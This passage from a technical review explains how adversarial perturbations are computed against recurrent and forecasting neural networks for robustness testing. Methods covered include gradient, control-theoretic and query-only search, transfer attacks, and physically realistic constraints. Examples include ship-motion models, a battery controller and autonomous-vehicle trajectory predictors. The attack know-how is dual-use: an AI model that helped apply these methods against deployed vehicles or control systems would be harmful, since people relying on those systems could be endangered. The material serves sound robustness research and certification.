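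The best attack also depends on which norm limits the budget. In the first system, the constant push has an $\ell_2$ norm of about 0.354. An attacker limited only by that $\ell_2$ norm does best by changing each input in proportion to the output's derivative with respect to that input. The last input then changes by 0.154 and the first by less than 0.001, and the output moves by 0.081, compared with 0.0497 under the constant push.

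### One step or many

Goodfellow and colleagues (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method, which does in general what the attacker did in the example:

$$\vartheta = \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_u J)$$

It computes the gradient once and moves every input to the edge of a maximum-norm budget. For a linear output like $x_{50}$, no perturbation within that budget can do better. For a real RNN, it relies on the model being roughly linear all the way to the edge. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this assumption on feedforward networks and found that they were more nonlinear along the sign method's direction than along random ones. The straight-line estimate was therefore less reliable in the direction the attack uses. (If $J$ is the squared distance from the original prediction, the sign method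 also needs a small random start, for the reason above.)

Projected gradient ascent takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$\vartheta \leftarrow \Pi_\varepsilon\big(\vartheta + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_\vartheta J)\big)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi_\varepsilon$ brings the perturbation back within the budget. With a maximum-norm budget, it clips each entry to the range $[-\varepsilon, \varepsilon]$. With an $\ell_2$ budget, it scales down the whole perturbation if its norm exceeds $\varepsilon$. This step can also enforce physical limits, such as how fast a rudder can turn. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made this the standard method for image classifiers and treated the sign method as its one-step version.

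### Searching for the gain directly

Frank and colleagues, and Revay and colleagues before them, drop the budget and use gradient ascent on the ratio of output change to input change. For very small perturbations, there is a neat way to see what this search is looking for. Collect all the derivatives $\partial \hat y_j/\partial u_k$ in one large matrix $M$, so that the output changes by about $M\vartheta$. The largest possible ratio is then the largest singular value of $M$, and one can find it by repeating

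$$\vartheta \leftarrow M^\top M \vartheta$$

and rescaling $\vartheta$ each time. Multiplying by $M$ follows the disturbance forwards through the model, and multiplying by $M^\top$ is a backward pass. Each round amplifies the most damaging pattern more than the others until it dominates. For larger perturbations $M$ itself changes, and ordinary gradient ascent takes over.

Frank and colleagues start from each recorded sequence in their validation data, change only the perturbation, and report the highest ratio over all the sequences. Their result therefore describes the model's sensitivity around ordinary sailing. Revay and colleagues let both input sequences vary, so their search can also reach conditions that no recording contains. It can find a higher ratio, but perhaps in weather that the ship will never meet. The ratio does not limit the size of the perturbation in either case, so a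 high value could come from a very small change or a very large one.

Hamelbeck and Schiffer (2025), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation*, use only the change in the last output as the numerator. They object that the whole-sequence ratio can hide sensitivity because it counts late inputs that cannot affect early outputs. In their example, the input changes by 4 and then by 3, while the output changes by 5 and then by 0. The whole-sequence ratio is 1, although the first step alone has a ratio of 1.25. The objection holds for that pair of sequences, but a search for the maximum ratio can set the second input change to zero and recover the 1.25. Measuring only the last output does make the results easier to interpret, because it shows which inputs matter for a prediction at a particular time.

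### The smallest change that produces a chosen output

In the problem that Papernot and colleagues posed, the attacker instead minimises the perturbation, and the prediction has to come close to a chosen output sequence $y^*$. Gradient methods cannot easily handle this constraint directly, so a common approach moves it into the objective:

$$\min_\vartheta\ \|\vartheta\|_2^2 + c\,\|S(u+\vartheta)-y^*\|_2^2$$

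The constant $c$ sets how heavily the objective penalises missing the target. In the 50-step example with a coefficient of 0.9, suppose the attacker wants to raise the last output by 0.05. With $c = 1$, the best compromise covers only 5 per cent of that distance, because the miss adds too little to the objective to justify a larger perturbation. With $c = 100$ it covers 84 per cent, and with $c = 1{,}000$ it covers 98 per cent. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, found the same problem with image classifiers. When $c$ was too small their attack rarely succeeded, and when it was too large the attack always succeeded but changed the image more than necessary. They chose $c$ by a modified binary search.

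A minimum-change search is useful when an engineer knows which output would be dangerous. If a predicted roll of 30 degrees would make a planning system abandon a manoeuvre, the search shows how small an input error could produce that prediction. A fixed-budget search shows how far the prediction could move when the input error is limited to, for example, the known error of a wind sensor.

### Targeted and untargeted attacks

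An attack is targeted if it steers the output towards a chosen sequence, and untargeted if it only drives it away from the original output. The attacker can use either objective with a fixed budget. For a target $y^*$, the attacker decreases the distance from $y^*$ instead of increasing the distance from $S(u)$, and leaves the rest of the algorithm unchanged. Some objectives fall in between, such as those of the attacks on forecasting models mentioned in *INTARG* (2026), which aim for overestimates or underestimates. For a ship, an overestimated roll angle might lead to cancelling a safe manoeuvre, while an underestimated one might lead to approving a dangerous one.

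*Fre-CW* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared several targeted attacks on a transformer and a linear model, neither of them recurrent, that forecast series such as weather and electricity use. The target was the true future series with every value raised by a tenth of its size, and all the attacks had the same budget. On the weather data, the transformer's forecasts were on average 0.216 from the target before any attack. The sign method reduced this to 0.196, projected gradient steps to 0.125, and a version of Carlini and Wagner's method to 0.093. The paper's own method, which also compares the frequencies in each series, reduced it to 0.086. On another dataset, the same four attacks reduced the distance only from 0.420 to between 0.340 and 0.359. Iteration can therefore help a lot, but how much depends on the data.

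### The first attacks on recurrent models

Before 2016, research on adversarial inputs for neural networks mostly concerned image classifiers. Papernot and colleagues showed that the existing methods also work on RNNs once the attacker unfolds the network, treating each time step as a separate layer. In their attack on a film-review classifier, they had to replace whole words, because a word can't be changed by a small amount such as 0.05 as a wind speed can. They chose the dictionary word whose numerical code differed from the original word's in roughly the direction that the Jacobian indicated, and repeated this for further words until the classification changed.

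Their second experiment is closer to modelling physical systems. They trained a small RNN on 100 synthetic pairs of sequences, each ten steps long, with five inputs and three outputs per step. To alter one output at one step, they picked inputs with a large derivative for that output and small derivatives for the rest. In their only example, the attack changes one output at step 5 and another at step 8, mainly by altering one input at step 4 and another at step 6. These gaps match the delays of one and two steps built into the data, so the Jacobian reflected the model's timing. They left a quantitative evaluation for later work.

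In 2019, an attack of this kind served as a software test. Dwarakanath, Ahuja and colleagues (2019), in *Metamorphic Testing of a Deep Learning based Forecaster*, examined an application that was already in use. It forecast quantities such as a computer system's memory use with an LSTM, and warned of an outage if a forecast crossed a threshold. Nobody could say what the correct forecast was for an arbitrary input, so the researchers checked how forecasts changed between related inputs. One of their tests looked for an input $X_p$ close to a real input $X_s$ whose forecast was twice as large. For this they minimised the sum of two losses, which with the doubling written out is

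$$\|X_s - X_p\|_2^2 + \big(2h(X_s) - h(X_p)\big)^2$$

where $h$ is the trained forecaster. The algorithm as printed leaves out the factor of 2. Without it, keeping the input unchanged would give a loss of zero, so the search would have nothing to look for. To keep all inputs positive, they wrote each one as the square of another variable and adjusted that variable instead. (An entry that is exactly zero then stays at zero, because the slope of a square is zero there.)

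The application failed the test, although it had passed the usual check on validation data. The paper doesn't report how small the input changes were or how many inputs could be altered this way, which makes the failure hard to interpret. Both losses have the same weight, so the search may produce less than a doubling. A doubled forecast may also be correct, since memory use might really double after a small early rise.

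Other researchers soon applied the image methods more widely in forecasting. *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) describes how Mode and Hoque used the sign method and an iterative version on LSTMs and other networks, and how Heinrich and colleagues used projected gradients against wind power forecasts. Most of this early work only replaced the image with a time series and the classification loss with a squared error.

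### Why a failed search proves nothing

Gradient ascent climbs the nearest hill, which may not be the highest. A recurrent model with one hidden state is enough to show this:

$$h_{k+1} = \tanh(2h_k + u_k)$$

Without any input, this model can rest at either 0.958 or −0.958. Suppose it starts at 0.958 and the attacker may change each of 30 inputs by up to 0.6. Raising every input by 0.6 moves the last state by only 0.03, because tanh is almost flat there. Lowering every input by 0.6 makes the state negative and moves the last state by 1.95. Both perturbations are local maxima, since any small allowed change to either one reduces the deviation. If the search starts from a small random perturbation, about half of all runs end at the first maximum and find a deviation 60 times too small.

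The gradient at the starting point predicts that lowering every input by 0.6 will move the last state by 0.06, which gives no indication of the larger change. The budget also matters greatly. With a budget of 0.5 instead of 0.6, the model stays on its positive side and the worst possible deviation is 0.16. We would therefore learn very little from a test at 0.5 about what happens just above it.

The usual precaution is to restart the search from different random points. Five runs will all miss the highest maximum 3 per cent of the time if half of all runs reach it, but 95 per cent of the time if only one run in a hundred does. Later runs can also use earlier results. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019), which searches for the smallest successful perturbation, starts new runs half as far from the original input as the best perturbation found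 so far.

Mądry and colleagues restarted their search 100,000 times for each of several images and found many separate maxima of very similar height, which gives some reason for optimism. They add that a much higher, isolated maximum could still exist. The result also comes from image classifiers, whereas a recurrent model with two resting states can have maxima of very different heights.

A search can also stop too soon. In the 50-step example, a search that starts near zero with a step size of 0.001 needs about 50 updates to reach the limit of 0.05. After 20 updates, it would find a deviation of about 0.02 instead of 0.0497. Continuing until the objective stops rising helps, but the objective can also stop rising in a flat region that isn't a maximum. For example, if the software rounds wind speeds to whole numbers before they reach the model, the derivative with respect to wind is zero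 almost everywhere, and a gradient search will find nothing however sensitive the model is.

Sometimes the attack itself is faulty. *AttackBench* (2024) compared 102 gradient attacks and found five programming errors. It also found that implementations of the same attack gave different results. A sensible check is to run the search first on a linear model like the one above, where the right answer is known.

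A successful search, by contrast, proves that the model is sensitive, because anyone can run the model on the two input sequences and confirm the ratio. The highest ratio found is the empirical gain, which is a lower bound on the true incremental gain.

The true gain could be slightly or many times higher than the search's estimate, and the search alone does not show which. *Self-Conditioning Enables Deep Sequential Reasoning in Flow Matching* (2026) calls such searches common practice and uses one on a different type of network to support the assumption that the network's gain stays bounded as problems get longer. The estimates levelled off at around 400, which makes the assumption more plausible, but a search that gets worse at longer problems could produce the same curve.

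Hamelbeck and Schiffer compared random search with gradient ascent on 100 RNNs trained to predict the water levels in three connected tanks. Both searches looked for the largest gain over sequences of up to 100 steps. The random search tried ten million random pairs of inputs, while gradient ascent ran from five random starts and kept the best result. The random search always found smaller gains, and the gap grew as the sequences got longer. In the worst long sequences that gradient ascent found, the two inputs were identical at first and differed only near the end, a pattern that random noise is very unlikely to produce.

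They also computed a certified bound, a proved upper limit on the gain. On average, it was less than 1 per cent above the result of gradient ascent for a single step and about 30 per cent above it for long sequences, so gradient ascent cannot have fallen far short of the true maximum. For the ship models, Frank and colleagues found no input sequence whose gain came close to their certified bounds. They attribute the gap to the bounds, which rest on quite cautious approximations. They may well be right, but a search that got stuck at low local maxima would have left the same gap.

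## How are attacks computed without gradients or in real time?

An attacker can't always use gradient ascent. It requires the model's weights, as well as the whole input sequence in advance, because the derivatives are computed backwards from the last step. Control theory helps when the attacker doesn't know the future inputs, such as the future wind when altering a wind signal while a ship is under way. If the attacker can only send inputs to the model and read its predictions, trial and error can replace the derivatives.

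### Steering the hidden state

A perturbed RNN has the same form as a system under control:

$$h_{k+1} = f(h_k,\; u_k + \vartheta_k)$$

The attacker uses the perturbation $\vartheta_k$ as a control signal to steer the hidden state $h_k$ to a region where the prediction is far from the original one.

Deka, Stipanović and Tomlin (2020), in *Dynamically Computing Adversarial Perturbations for Recurrent Neural Networks*, use this view to compute each perturbation as the corresponding input arrives. They choose a function $V(h)$ that grows as the attack succeeds, such as half the squared distance between the perturbed and unperturbed hidden states. At every step they push in the direction that raises $V$ fastest:

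$$\vartheta_k = \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(B_k^\top \nabla V(h_k)\big)$$

As before, $B_k$ holds the derivatives of the next hidden state with respect to the present input, and $\alpha$ is the largest change allowed. The rule uses only the present input, the present hidden states and one Jacobian, so the total computation grows in proportion to the length of the sequence, as it does for a single pass of backpropagation through time. The attack saves time by going through the sequence once instead of dozens of times and by never waiting for later inputs. It is still white-box, since the attacker needs the weights to compute $B_k$.

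The disadvantage is that the rule uses only information from the present moment. This does no harm in the earlier 50-step example with a coefficient of 0.9, because once a small nudge has separated the two states, the rule keeps pushing in the same direction, which is the most damaging perturbation possible. With a coefficient of −0.9, the rule fails. The difference between the states would change sign at every step without further perturbation, but the rule pushes in the direction of the present difference and so cancels most of the previous push's effect. The output changes by 0.0026, although a change of 0.0497 is possible. This problem doesn't arise in the continuous-time version of the RNN for which Deka and colleagues derive the rule, because the state changes only slightly from one moment to the next. Evaluating $V$ at the predicted next state would fix the rule in the −0.9 example.

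### When does a damaging perturbation have to exist?

The same paper proves a condition under which an attacker can always drive the hidden states apart. Let $e$ be the difference between the perturbed and unperturbed states. In continuous time it follows

$$\dot e = A\,e + B\,\vartheta$$

where $A$ describes how the difference develops by itself and $B$ how the perturbation feeds into it. The condition uses the matrix measure,

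$$\mu(A) = \lim_{\theta\to 0^+}\frac{\|I+\theta A\|-1}{\theta},$$

which is the fastest rate at which $A$ can make any difference grow. If $\mu(-A)$ is negative at all times, every difference grows even without further pushes, and the theorem says that some perturbation makes the states move steadily apart. For one real-time version of the attack, the proof also requires that $B^\top e$ is zero only when $e$ is zero, so that the input can always push along the existing difference.

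The first requirement can hold only for part of a long run, because the values in a tanh network's hidden state stay between −1 and 1, so differences between two hidden states cannot grow forever. In the earlier model $h_{k+1}=\tanh(2h_k+u_k)$, small differences double at each step near zero but shrink to about a sixth at each step near the resting value of 0.958. The second requirement is easy to meet if the network has as many inputs as hidden values. A ship model with six inputs and a hundred hidden values can't meet it, because some differences always lie in directions in which no input can directly change the state.

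A model can also be sensitive without meeting the condition. In the system with coefficient 0.9, every difference shrinks by itself, but a steady perturbation still moves the output. Deka and colleagues' upper bound on the separation may be more useful to a designer. It grows exponentially with the strength of the recurrent connections but only in proportion to that of the input connections, so the recurrent weights affect the bound more.

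### Four classifiers

Deka and colleagues tested their attacks on four trained classification networks. The smallest was a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler relative of the LSTM, with a hidden state of two numbers. It classified sine waves by period with about 97 per cent accuracy. Changing each input by 0.15 was enough to turn confident correct answers into confident wrong ones.

A simple RNN that read images of handwritten digits one row at a time fell from 96 per cent accuracy to 61 per cent when the attack could change each pixel by 0.05, and to 30 per cent at 0.1. The attack was also used on an LSTM that judged film reviews, where it replaced words during a single pass through each review.

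In the remaining example, which is the closest to a physical system, a GRU recognised what a person was doing from nine accelerometer and gyroscope signals. The attack made it misclassify every tested recording of sitting or standing, but only 21 per cent of the recordings of lying down. It could make the GRU classify standing as sitting every time, and as walking 77 per cent of the time. Some activities are evidently much closer together than others in the network's hidden state.

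None of these networks predicts how a physical system will move. A classifier's label flips once the hidden state crosses a boundary, but a ship model's predictions change gradually, so these success rates are little help in estimating how far an attack would shift a predicted roll angle.

### Planning ahead

An attacker who knows the future inputs can plan the whole perturbation by solving an optimal control problem. Deka and colleagues did this with standard control software, rewarding a large final $V$ and penalising large perturbations. On a sine wave, the resulting perturbation and the one from the step-by-step rule changed sign at about the same times, and both made the network more than 94 per cent confident in the wrong answer.

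That is thin evidence that planning is unnecessary, and Chen and Zhu (2019), in *Optimal Attack against Autoregressive Models by Manipulating the Environment*, give an example where its absence is disastrous. The models they attack are not neural networks. An autoregressive model forecasts the next value of a series as a weighted sum of the last few values, and then feeds its forecasts back in to look further ahead. Their attacker doesn't falsify the readings but pushes the real quantity, so that the forecaster correctly observes a manipulated world. The aim is to bring the forecasts $\hat y$ close to a target $y^*$ with little effort:

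$$\min\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \big(\hat y_{t+1|t}-y^*_{t+1|t}\big)^2+\lambda\sum_t\vartheta_t^2\Big]$$

The subscript $t+1|t$ marks a forecast made at time $t$ about time $t+1$, and $\lambda$ sets the price of each push. If the real quantity follows a linear law, this is a linear-quadratic regulator (LQR) problem, one of the basic problems of control theory, and it has an exact solution:

$$\vartheta_t = -K_t x_t + r_t$$

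Here $x_t$ lists the recent values. The attacker computes $K_t$ and $r_t$ beforehand, working backwards from the end. During the attack, each push takes only a multiplication and an addition, and accounts for any random noise that has already moved the system.

In one experiment, the attacker wanted the forecasts of an oscillating series to have half its swing. The average cost was 133.9 without an attack, and the LQR attack reduced it to 11.5. A greedy attacker, who minimised only the cost of the next step, raised it to 1,492. To correct one forecast, the greedy attacker has to overcompensate for the earlier values, which leaves a larger value to compensate for later. With the coefficients in this experiment, the manipulated values eventually grow by about 22 per cent per step.

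For nonlinear systems, Chen and Zhu's attacker uses model predictive control, making a new plan after every perturbation. Each plan comes from iterative LQR, which approximates the system as linear around a trial path, solves the resulting problem exactly, and repeats around the improved path. On a nonlinear model of US economic growth, planning reduced the attacker's objective from 6.87 × 10⁻⁴ to 3.03 × 10⁻⁴. The greedy attack did almost as well here, at 3.23 × 10⁻⁴, so the benefit of planning evidently depends on the system.

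An attacker who knows neither the system nor the forecaster can first estimate models of both from observations. In Chen and Zhu's test, the attacker watched for 17 steps without interfering, fitted linear models to the series and its forecasts, and then attacked while continuing to refit the models. The average cost was 4.20, compared with 1.43 for an attacker who knew everything. Much of the difference came from a few erratic steps just after the attack began, when the fitted models were still poor. The attacker sent no queries and only had to see forecasts the victim was already making.

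### Forecasts that mislead a controller

The attacks described so far try to change a prediction. When a controller acts on that prediction, the largest error may not be the most harmful. *Adversarial Examples for Model-Based Control* (Li, Topcu and Chinchali, 2022) studies this with two controllers that are also not neural networks, LQR and a form of model predictive control with limits on its actions. In the paper's main example, a battery operator uses a forecast of electricity demand to decide how much to charge or discharge each hour, aiming to keep the battery half full.

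Let $S$ be the real demand and $\hat S$ the falsified forecast. For LQR without limits, the extra cost is exactly

$$\Delta J = (\hat S-S)^\top\,\Psi\,(\hat S-S)$$

where the matrix $\Psi$ depends only on the battery's dynamics and on how the controller weighs its costs. If the attacker may change the forecast by an $\ell_2$ norm of at most $\delta$, the worst change points along the eigenvector of $\Psi$ with the largest eigenvalue $\lambda_1$, and it adds $\delta^2\lambda_1$ to the cost. This pattern is the same whatever the real demand or the initial charge, so an attacker can compute it once and add it to any forecast.

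On real demand data covering 120 hours, budgets of 2, 7 and 20 raised the cost by an average of 85, 1,000 and 8,500 per cent. The worst pattern has the same sign in every hour and is strongest at the beginning, because an error in the first hour affects the battery's charge for the remaining 119. It raises the cost about 100 times as much as a typical random error of the same size. The increases are also large because the calculation assumes that the controller fixes its plan for all 120 hours at the start, which is unusual. A controller that measured the charge every hour and planned again would correct much of the error.

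Other attacks push the controller towards its limits. Li and colleagues compute these by calculating how the planned actions change with the forecast and taking one gradient step. With the largest budget, they raised the highest planned action by 53 per cent, to the controller's limit, and raised the total energy moved by 12 per cent. The attack on the highest action altered only a few consecutive hours, while the attack on total energy altered nearly all of them. Neither raised the operating cost nearly as much as the attack designed to raise it, so someone who monitored only the cost could miss them. A perturbed forecast can also leave the controller with no plan that satisfies all its constraints.

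### Searching with queries alone

An attacker who doesn't know the weights can still do far better than random guessing. In the 50-step example, random signs almost never all agree, but flipping one sign at a time and keeping each flip that raises the output finds the best signs in 51 runs. This works only because the system is linear. In a nonlinear model, the best sign at one step can depend on the signs at the others.

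Evolutionary and swarm methods work with many candidates at once. In differential evolution, the search makes a new candidate by adding the scaled difference between two existing candidates to the best one, and keeps the newcomer if it does more damage than the candidate it would replace. In particle swarm optimisation, each candidate $\vartheta_i$ moves with a velocity $v_i$:

$$v_i \leftarrow w\,v_i + c_1 r_1(p_i-\vartheta_i)+c_2 r_2(g-\vartheta_i), \qquad \vartheta_i \leftarrow \vartheta_i + v_i$$

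Here $p_i$ is the best perturbation this candidate has found so far, $g$ is the best any candidate has found, and $r_1$ and $r_2$ are random numbers between 0 and 1. The constants $w$, $c_1$ and $c_2$ balance the candidate's momentum against the pull of $p_i$ and $g$.

### A car that seems to change lanes

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*, used both gradients and particle swarm optimization to compute attacks. A self-driving car tracks the recent positions of nearby vehicles and predicts where they will go. The attacker drives one of those vehicles along a path that makes the prediction wrong. All three models they attacked contain recurrent parts. FQA uses an LSTM, GRIP++ combines a GRU with convolutional layers, and Trajectron++ uses both an LSTM and a GRU.

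The altered path must be one a real car could drive. No position may differ from the original by more than 1 metre, which keeps a car driving in the centre of its lane from leaving it. Speed, acceleration and the rate of change of acceleration must stay within three standard deviations of their averages in the data. If a perturbation $\Delta$ breaks any limit, the algorithm shrinks it to $\theta\Delta$, using the largest $\theta$ between 0 and 1 that satisfies every limit.

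How strict these limits are depends on the data. On the city dataset Apolloscape, they allow forward acceleration or braking of 9.9 metres per second squared, which is about what a car can manage in an emergency stop on a dry road and seems too high for normal driving. On the highway dataset, the limit is 1.5. Loose limits don't explain the whole effect, because the average error of Trajectron++ still rose from 2.3 to 9.6 metres under the stricter highway limit.

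Across ten combinations of models and datasets, the gradient attack raised the average position error by 167 per cent and the error at the last predicted position by 150 per cent. In 62.2 per cent of the attacks, the average deviation exceeded 1.85 metres, or half a lane. When Zhang and colleagues lowered the limit from 1 metre to 0.2 metres on Apolloscape, the average error still rose by 86 per cent, but only 27 per cent of the deviations exceeded half a lane. Keeping the predictions wrong for three seconds was also harder, with 22 per cent exceeding half a lane.

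Good accuracy on ordinary data didn't protect a model from attack. On Apolloscape, Trajectron++ had a lower average error than FQA before the attack (1.31 metres versus 2.37) but a higher one under attack (7.11 metres versus 5.64). Zhang and colleagues explain that FQA relies mainly on the last two positions, so changes to earlier ones have little effect on it.

These are true errors, unlike many of the figures in this field, because the attacker decides where the car goes next. They don't necessarily reveal a defect in the model, since a human driver might also misread a car that drifts towards the next lane and then stays in its own. In one example, moving a car by at most 0.5 metres raised the average deviation to the left from 0.18 to 1.27 metres. The self-driving software would have responded to the apparent lane change by braking at 12 metres per second squared. The researchers also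 reproduced a false lane change and the resulting braking in a simulator with the driving software Baidu Apollo 6.0.

A real attacker would have to compute the path before knowing where the surrounding traffic will be. Zhang and colleagues tested this in 75 scenarios where the attacker predicted the other vehicles' movements. The attack kept 95 per cent of its effect, because the targeted model's prediction depends mostly on the attacking car's own path.

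On Apolloscape, the only dataset used to test it, the particle swarm did about as well as gradient ascent but used larger perturbations. This is encouraging for black-box testing, but the search had to choose only 12 numbers, two coordinates for each of six positions. The result doesn't suggest that ten particles could handle the 5,400 numbers of a ship perturbation.

### What the searches cost

Newer evidence comes from *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins*, the 2026 study of networks that replace slow physics simulations. Three of its four networks have no recurrent part, while the fourth reads part of its input with a GRU. The attacks change only a few of the input numbers, and differential evolution chooses both which numbers to change and their new values. The number of candidates grows with the number of changes allowed, and so does the cost:

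| Search | Settings | Model runs per attack |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, Zhang and colleagues | Up to 100 iterations | 100, each with a backward pass |
| Particle swarm, Zhang and colleagues | 10 particles, up to 100 iterations | 1,000 |
| Differential evolution, one number changed | 40 candidates, 150 generations | 6,000 |
| Differential evolution, ten numbers changed | 400 candidates, 150 generations | 60,000 |

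An attack took about two minutes, because the networks are fast. If every run took a minute, 60,000 runs would take six weeks.

In the study, an attack succeeded if it moved the prediction by more than 30 per cent. With three or more changes allowed, differential evolution succeeded on the network with the GRU in 94 to 100 per cent of cases, and projected gradient ascent in 6 to 44 per cent. On one of the networks without a recurrent part, gradient ascent did better, succeeding in 82 per cent of cases against 66 per cent when ten changes were allowed. The paper attributes the difference to poorly behaved gradients in some networks. That is plausible, but differential evolution was also allowed many more model runs.

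The comparison with random search is more lopsided. On the network with the GRU, random changes to three numbers succeeded for 1 per cent of test inputs and differential evolution for 94.5 per cent. But random search had 50 tries per input and differential evolution up to 18,000. If every random try had the same chance of success, 18,000 tries would have produced at least one success for about 97 per cent of inputs. The chance surely varies between inputs, which would lower that figure, but a fair test would have given both methods the same number of tries.

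### Attacks that carry over to another model

An attacker can avoid querying the target model by training a substitute model on similar data, computing a perturbation with the substitute's gradients, and applying it to the target. This works only if the perturbation transfers, meaning that it also harms a model it was not designed for.

Zhang and colleagues measured transfer on Apolloscape by dividing the error that a perturbation caused in the target model by the error it caused in the model used to compute it. The table gives the averages over their six measures of error:

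| Target model | Perturbation from FQA | Perturbation from GRIP++ | Perturbation from Trajectron++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| FQA | – | 60.8% | 64.7% |
| GRIP++ | 42.8% | – | 39.5% |
| Trajectron++ | 16.5% | 15.5% | – |

About 90 per cent of the transferred perturbations increased the target's error at least slightly. The percentages somewhat overstate the transfer because they include the error the target makes without any attack. The choice of target still matters more than the choice of source. FQA, the simplest of the three models, was easy to mislead with perturbations from either of the others. Trajectron++ was hard to mislead this way, although it did worse than FQA when attacked directly. Zhang and colleagues suspect that Trajectron++ uses more features of the path, and that a perturbation designed for a simpler model doesn't fully exploit them.

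Transfer was weaker between the neural operators. Perturbations that changed a single number and worked on the network with the GRU succeeded on the others 2 to 6 per cent of the time, and the highest rate between any two networks was 36 per cent. The paper suggests combining several different networks as a defence. This should help against an attacker who has attacked only one of them, but one who can query the combination can search for a perturbation that changes the combined prediction.

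## How are attacks kept to realistic gusts and control movements?

So far, no search on ship models has been restricted to input sequences that real weather or a real crew could cause. Frank and colleagues, for instance, let their search add any real number to any of the ship's six inputs at any second, so it may find a high gain for an input sequence that no ship could receive.

An attack with a small budget can still produce physically impossible inputs. The ship model receives the wind direction as the sine and cosine of an angle, so an angle of zero gives the pair (0, 1). If an attacker adds 0.1 to both numbers, the result is (0.1, 1.1). The squares of a sine and cosine must add up to 1, but these add up to 1.22, so the new pair doesn't correspond to any wind direction. Turning the wind by 8 degrees moves the pair about as far in the $\ell_2$ norm and is physically possible.

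A norm also doesn't depend on the order of the steps. Suppose a motor turns the rudder by at most 3 degrees per second. Holding the rudder 2 degrees off course for 900 seconds gives a perturbation with an $\ell_2$ norm of 60. Switching between 2 degrees left and 2 degrees right every second gives the same norm, but the motor would have to turn the rudder 4 degrees per second. The fast gradient sign method tends to produce the second kind of perturbation, because it jumps from one edge of the budget to the other whenever the gradient changes sign.

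Whether an input can jump suddenly depends on what it records. A rudder command can jump, but a measured rudder angle can't, because the rudder moves only as fast as its motor allows. Frank and colleagues use the signals sent to the actuators, so a sudden jump is a legitimate input for their models, though the models can only have learned the rudder's delay if the training data contain similar jumps. An intruder who falsifies data isn't limited by the weather or the motor, only by whatever checks the receiving software makes.

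### Limits on size and speed of change

Let $v_k = u_k + \vartheta_k$ be one perturbed input, such as the measured rudder angle. The simplest physical limits are

$$v_{\min} \le v_k \le v_{\max}, \qquad |v_{k+1}-v_k| \le r\,\Delta t$$

where $r$ is the fastest rate of change and $\Delta t$ is the time between steps. The limits apply to $v$ and not to $\vartheta$ alone, because a rudder that is already turning at full speed can't be made to turn faster.

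After each gradient step, projected gradient ascent has to find the nearest sequence that satisfies these limits. Clipping each value is enough for the amplitude limit, but the rate limit is harder because it links neighbouring time steps. Suppose a gradient step produces rudder angles of 0, 0, 10, 0 and 0 degrees, and the rudder can turn 2 degrees per time step. Going through the sequence and cutting every change to 2 degrees gives 0, 0, 2, 0, 0, which is allowed, but the nearest allowed sequence is 0.4, 2.4, 4.4, 2.4, 0.4. It starts turning the rudder earlier and so keeps more than twice as much of the peak. Finding it requires solving a quadratic program, a standard type of optimisation problem, after every gradient step.

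Zhang and colleagues shrank the whole perturbation to their car paths until it satisfied every limit. This takes less computation, but over 900 seconds, a single step that changes too fast would weaken the perturbation at every other step too.

Another approach is to subtract a penalty for roughness from the objective:

$$\max_\vartheta\; J(\vartheta) - \rho \sum_k \|\vartheta_{k+1}-\vartheta_k\|^2$$

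The constant $\rho$ sets how heavily changes between steps are penalized, but it doesn't limit their size. In the 50-step example with a coefficient of −0.9, the worst perturbation alternated between 0.05 and −0.05. With $\rho = 0.1$ and the last output as $J$, the best alternating perturbation is about half as large, but it still reverses at every step. Someone has to check afterwards whether the real system could follow such changes. The penalty also discourages fast changes that really happen, such as a sharp gust.

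### Variables that cannot leave the valid range

The problem with the wind direction disappears if the search changes the angle $\alpha$ and computes the two inputs from it. The chain rule gives the derivative it needs:

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \alpha} = \cos\alpha\,\frac{\partial J}{\partial(\sin\alpha)} - \sin\alpha\,\frac{\partial J}{\partial(\cos\alpha)}$$

Every value of $\alpha$ is a real direction, and the engineer can state the budget in degrees and compare it with the error of a wind vane. One could instead divide the sine-cosine pair by its length after each step, which would turn (0.1, 1.1) into a wind direction of about 5 degrees. This has to be done in the original units, because standardising the sine and cosine separately generally moves the valid pairs from a circle onto an ellipse.

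To keep a rudder within its maximum angle, the search can set $v_k = v_{\max}\tanh(z_k)$ and adjust $z_k$ freely. But at 99 per cent of the maximum angle, tanh has only 2 per cent of its slope at zero, so the search slows down where the most damaging values often lie. Using $v_{k+1} = v_k + r\,\Delta t\,\tanh(z_k)$ instead guarantees the rate limit, but the angle can still drift past its maximum. With a good model of the motor, the search can adjust the commands and use the model to calculate the angles.

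### Gusts and control movements described by a few numbers

All these methods still let the search choose a value for every second. An engineer can restrict it much further by fixing the shape of the disturbance. Aircraft designers commonly describe a single gust by a one-minus-cosine curve, which Lakshmanan, Balatti and colleagues (2024), in *Experimental and numerical gust identification using deep learning models*, use to generate training data. With a start time $t_0$ added, it is

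$$w(t) = \frac{w_0}{2}\left[1-\cos\left(\frac{2\pi (t-t_0)}{T}\right)\right] \quad \text{for } t_0 \le t \le t_0+T$$

and zero at all other times. The wind rises smoothly to the height $w_0$, halfway through the gust, and falls back to zero after $T$ seconds.

For an aircraft, $T$ is the time it takes to fly through the gust, which is the gust's length in metres divided by the airspeed. According to Lakshmanan and colleagues, the European rules for civil aircraft use lengths from 18 to 214 metres. An aircraft at 200 metres per second crosses these in 0.09 to 1.07 seconds, so a model that takes one sample per second, like the ship models, could miss most of them. The rules also tie the gust's height to its length and the altitude, so an attacker who keeps to them can choose only the length and the start time. Longer gusts are stronger, and the reference gust speed falls from 17.07 metres per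 second at sea level to 6.36 at 18,288 metres.

Control movements have simple shapes too:

| Shape | What the control does | Free numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Step | Jumps to a new value and stays there | Size, start time |
| Ramp | Moves to a new value at a steady rate and stays there | Size, start time, duration of the movement |
| Pulse | Jumps to a new value and later jumps back | Size, start time, duration |

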